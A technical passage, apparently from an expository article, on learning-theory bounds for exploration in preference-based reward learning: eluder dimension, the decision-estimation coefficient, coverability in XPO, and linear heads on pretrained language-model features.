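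m ≤ eluder dimension ≤ 4^m.

The upper limit comes from Ramsey theory. In an eluder sequence, the function for position i agrees with the base before i, differs from it at i, and may do anything later. We can colour each pair of positions i < j red if function i agrees with the base at input j, and blue if it doesn't. Among any 4^m positions, there must be m whose pairs all have the same colour. These m positions form a star if the colour is red and a threshold sequence if it is blue. Some classes do have an exponential gap, with eluder dimension N but longest star and threshold sequences only of order log N.

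The star number also determines how many labels an active learner must request, and a class can be learned online exactly when its threshold dimension is finite. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Hanneke that every infinite class of two-valued functions has an infinite eluder sequence, so with two-valued rewards only finite classes can have a finite eluder dimension. Infinite classes of graded rewards can also have a finite dimension because the definition ignores differences smaller than ε.

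### A hard problem or a loose bound

A huge eluder dimension may mean that no algorithm can learn quickly, or only that this analysis fails. For the ReLU unit, Dong and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) trials in the worst case to find a nearly best input, even without noise. They illustrate this with a reward of max(w·x − 0.9, 0) on the unit sphere. For d = 100, only about one direction in 10^37 has a positive reward, and the reward is zero everywhere else, which gives the learner no indication of where to look.

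The bound can also be loose, as it was for threshold functions. Another example is the class in which a single unknown answer has reward 1, with one added answer that always has reward 2. The added answer barely changes the star number and the eluder dimension, but the learner picks it from the start and has no regret.

In another example from Dong and colleagues, which falls between these cases, the true reward is linear but the learner's class contains all two-layer networks of width d. A learner that knew the reward was linear could find the weights from d noiseless trials. An optimistic learner takes exponentially many, because it keeps testing inputs where the reward might still have a bump. Some functions in the class do have such a bump, so a learner must search for it to guarantee finding the best input for every function in the class.

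Dong and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model that predicts the reward and its slope and curvature, then moves to the input with the highest predicted reward. For two-layer networks, its regret against the worst approximate local maximum grows like T^(3/4), and the bound does not depend on the eluder dimension. But ViOlin measures slopes by comparing noiseless rewards at nearly identical inputs, and a person's choice between two texts does not provide such rewards.

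The decision-estimation coefficient, which also handled the "cheating" options earlier, can tell a hard problem from a loose bound. Suppose the learner has an estimate f̂ and draws its next option x from a distribution q. For a price ρ on information, the coefficient is

dec(ρ) = min over q, max over f, of E[f(best) − f(x) − ρ·(f(x) − f̂(x))²].

The first two terms are the reward lost if f is true. The last is a credit for choosing options that would expose f̂ as wrong. If the learner uses the minimising q in every round, then its expected regret is at most

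T·dec(ρ) + ρ·(total squared estimation error),

which follows from adding up the definition with f set to the true function. For A unrelated options the coefficient is at most A/ρ, and with an estimation error of order log N the best choice of ρ gives regret of order √(AT·log N).

Suppose one of n answers has reward 1 and the estimate is 0 everywhere. The best q is then uniform, and the coefficient is 1 − (1 + ρ)/n. This equals 0.90 for n = 1,000 and ρ = 100, and becomes small only when ρ is close to n. Adding the answer with reward 2 reduces the coefficient to 0.

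*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proves that a coefficient of this kind, with a more general measure of distance, also gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm. The upper and lower bounds match except for the estimation term. Foster and Rakhlin build their monograph around this result. The coefficient must still be large for any class of neural reward models that contains the ReLU bumps, because the problem is hard for every algorithm. Any better guarantee has to assume something about which rewards, answers or policies occur.

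### Coverability and XPO

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen et al.) replaces the eluder dimension with coverability, an assumption about the policies. Coverability is small when the policies in a class tend to produce overlapping outcomes. It does not help on the ReLU problem if the class has a policy for each possible bump, because the outcomes of those policies have almost no overlap and coverability is also exponential.

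But with the KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, every optimal policy stays within a factor e^η of the reference policy, as in the analysis of greedy sampling. Coverability is therefore at most e^η, however complicated the reward model is. This bound is 2.7 at η = 1, 148 at η = 5 and 22,000 at η = 10. As before, solving the hard cases improves the penalised objective only a little. For example, if the reference policy is uniform on the sphere in 100 dimensions and the bump has height 1, the optimal policy puts half its probability on the bump only when η reaches about 85.

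Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method by Xie and colleagues that SE-POPO narrowly beat on language models, takes this route. Its guarantee depends on coverability, and it explores without a confidence set. To see how, take the formula for the best penalised policy π under a reward r and average its logarithm over the reference policy's answers:

(1/η)·log Z − E_ref[r] = −(1/η)·E_ref[log(π/π_ref)].

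The left side is the best penalised value under r, minus the reference policy's reward. Subtracting that reward removes the arbitrary constant in r. An optimistic learner favours reward functions that make this difference large. The right side contains only the policy, so XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of answers sampled from the reference policy. This has the same effect as favouring optimistic reward functions.

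Two difficulties remain. Chen and colleagues allow the true reward to lie outside the class by a small error, but their bound multiplies that error by coverability. At η = 5, an error of 0.01 could then add 1.5 to the bound, more than the whole range of rewards. The bound also still depends on the covering number N. If every weight of a network with 8 billion weights counts as a free parameter, log N is at least of order 8 billion, and the least-squares confidence set would need more than a trillion labels to guarantee a typical error of ten percentage points. Asghari and colleagues improved a 9-billion-parameter model with fewer than 20,000 labels, so counting weights overstates how many different reward functions training is likely to reach.

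### Linear heads on pretrained features

A common defence of the linear theory is that reward models are often linear in a sense. Developers replace the next-token prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a linear head that turns the model's final internal vector into one number. If they freeze the rest and train only the head, the reward is w·φ(x) with φ fixed, and the linear bounds apply. The number of features d is the length of the internal vector, typically 4,096 for a model with 8 billion weights.

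That is far smaller than 8 billion, but still large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret of d√T averages more than one unit per round until T reaches d², or about 17 million comparisons. Bringing average regret down to 0.1 takes 1.7 billion. Assuming people care about only a few of the features doesn't necessarily help. Dong and colleagues prove that if the reward is one unknown coordinate of a point on the unit sphere, and the labels have standard normal noise, any algorithm needs on the order of d labels to find even a local maximum. A point that tests all the coordinates at once has a value of only about 1/√d in each, so the signal is weak compared with the noise.

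Information gain is a more realistic measure than the count d, which weights every direction in feature space equally. Suppose feature vectors have length at most 1, S = 1 and ε = 0.1. If they can point in any of the 4,096 directions at full length, the critical information gain is about 92,000. If they instead fill an ellipsoid whose i-th axis has length 1/i, it is about 250. Directions in which answers hardly differ can't change the reward by much, so the learner can mostly ignore them, provided the true weights are of moderate size. If people's preferences depend on differences along a short axis, the head needs a large weight there, so S grows and the reduction in information gain is smaller. Applying the theory to a particular reward model therefore requires measuring both how its features are spread and how large a weight vector fits people's preferences.

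A linear function of the frozen features must also approximate the true reward closely. As with any linear class, an approximation error of ε can add about √d·ε to the regret per round in the worst case. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.64, which is most of the range if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Full fine-tuning breaks the assumption because φ then changes with the labels. The learner can choose weighted sums of any features the network could learn, instead of only the known ones. A single trainable ReLU layer between the frozen features and the head is enough to make the bumps possible again. Dwaracherla and colleagues put similar small networks on top of a frozen language model, so the linear bound doesn't cover their experiment either. How much this raises the eluder dimension depends on which answers can occur, since the exponential lower bound needs inputs in nearly every direction.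 If the features of real answers filled only a 20-dimensional sphere, the lower bound at ε = 0.1 would be about 10 million, compared with more than 10^1,000 for all 4,096 dimensions.

The bounds for neural reward models may be better if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. The reward is then nearly linear in the changes, and its features are the derivatives of the original network's output with respect to each trained weight. These features define the neural tangent kernel. There are as many features as trained weights, so d is too large to give a useful bound. The kernel's information gain could be much smaller, depending on the network and the answers. Dong and colleagues point out that it can't always be small, because if it were, regret bounds based on this kernel would guarantee fast learning on the ReLU problems that no algorithm can solve quickly. The linear approximation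 also gets worse as training moves the weights further, and any error it leaves means the true reward is outside the class.
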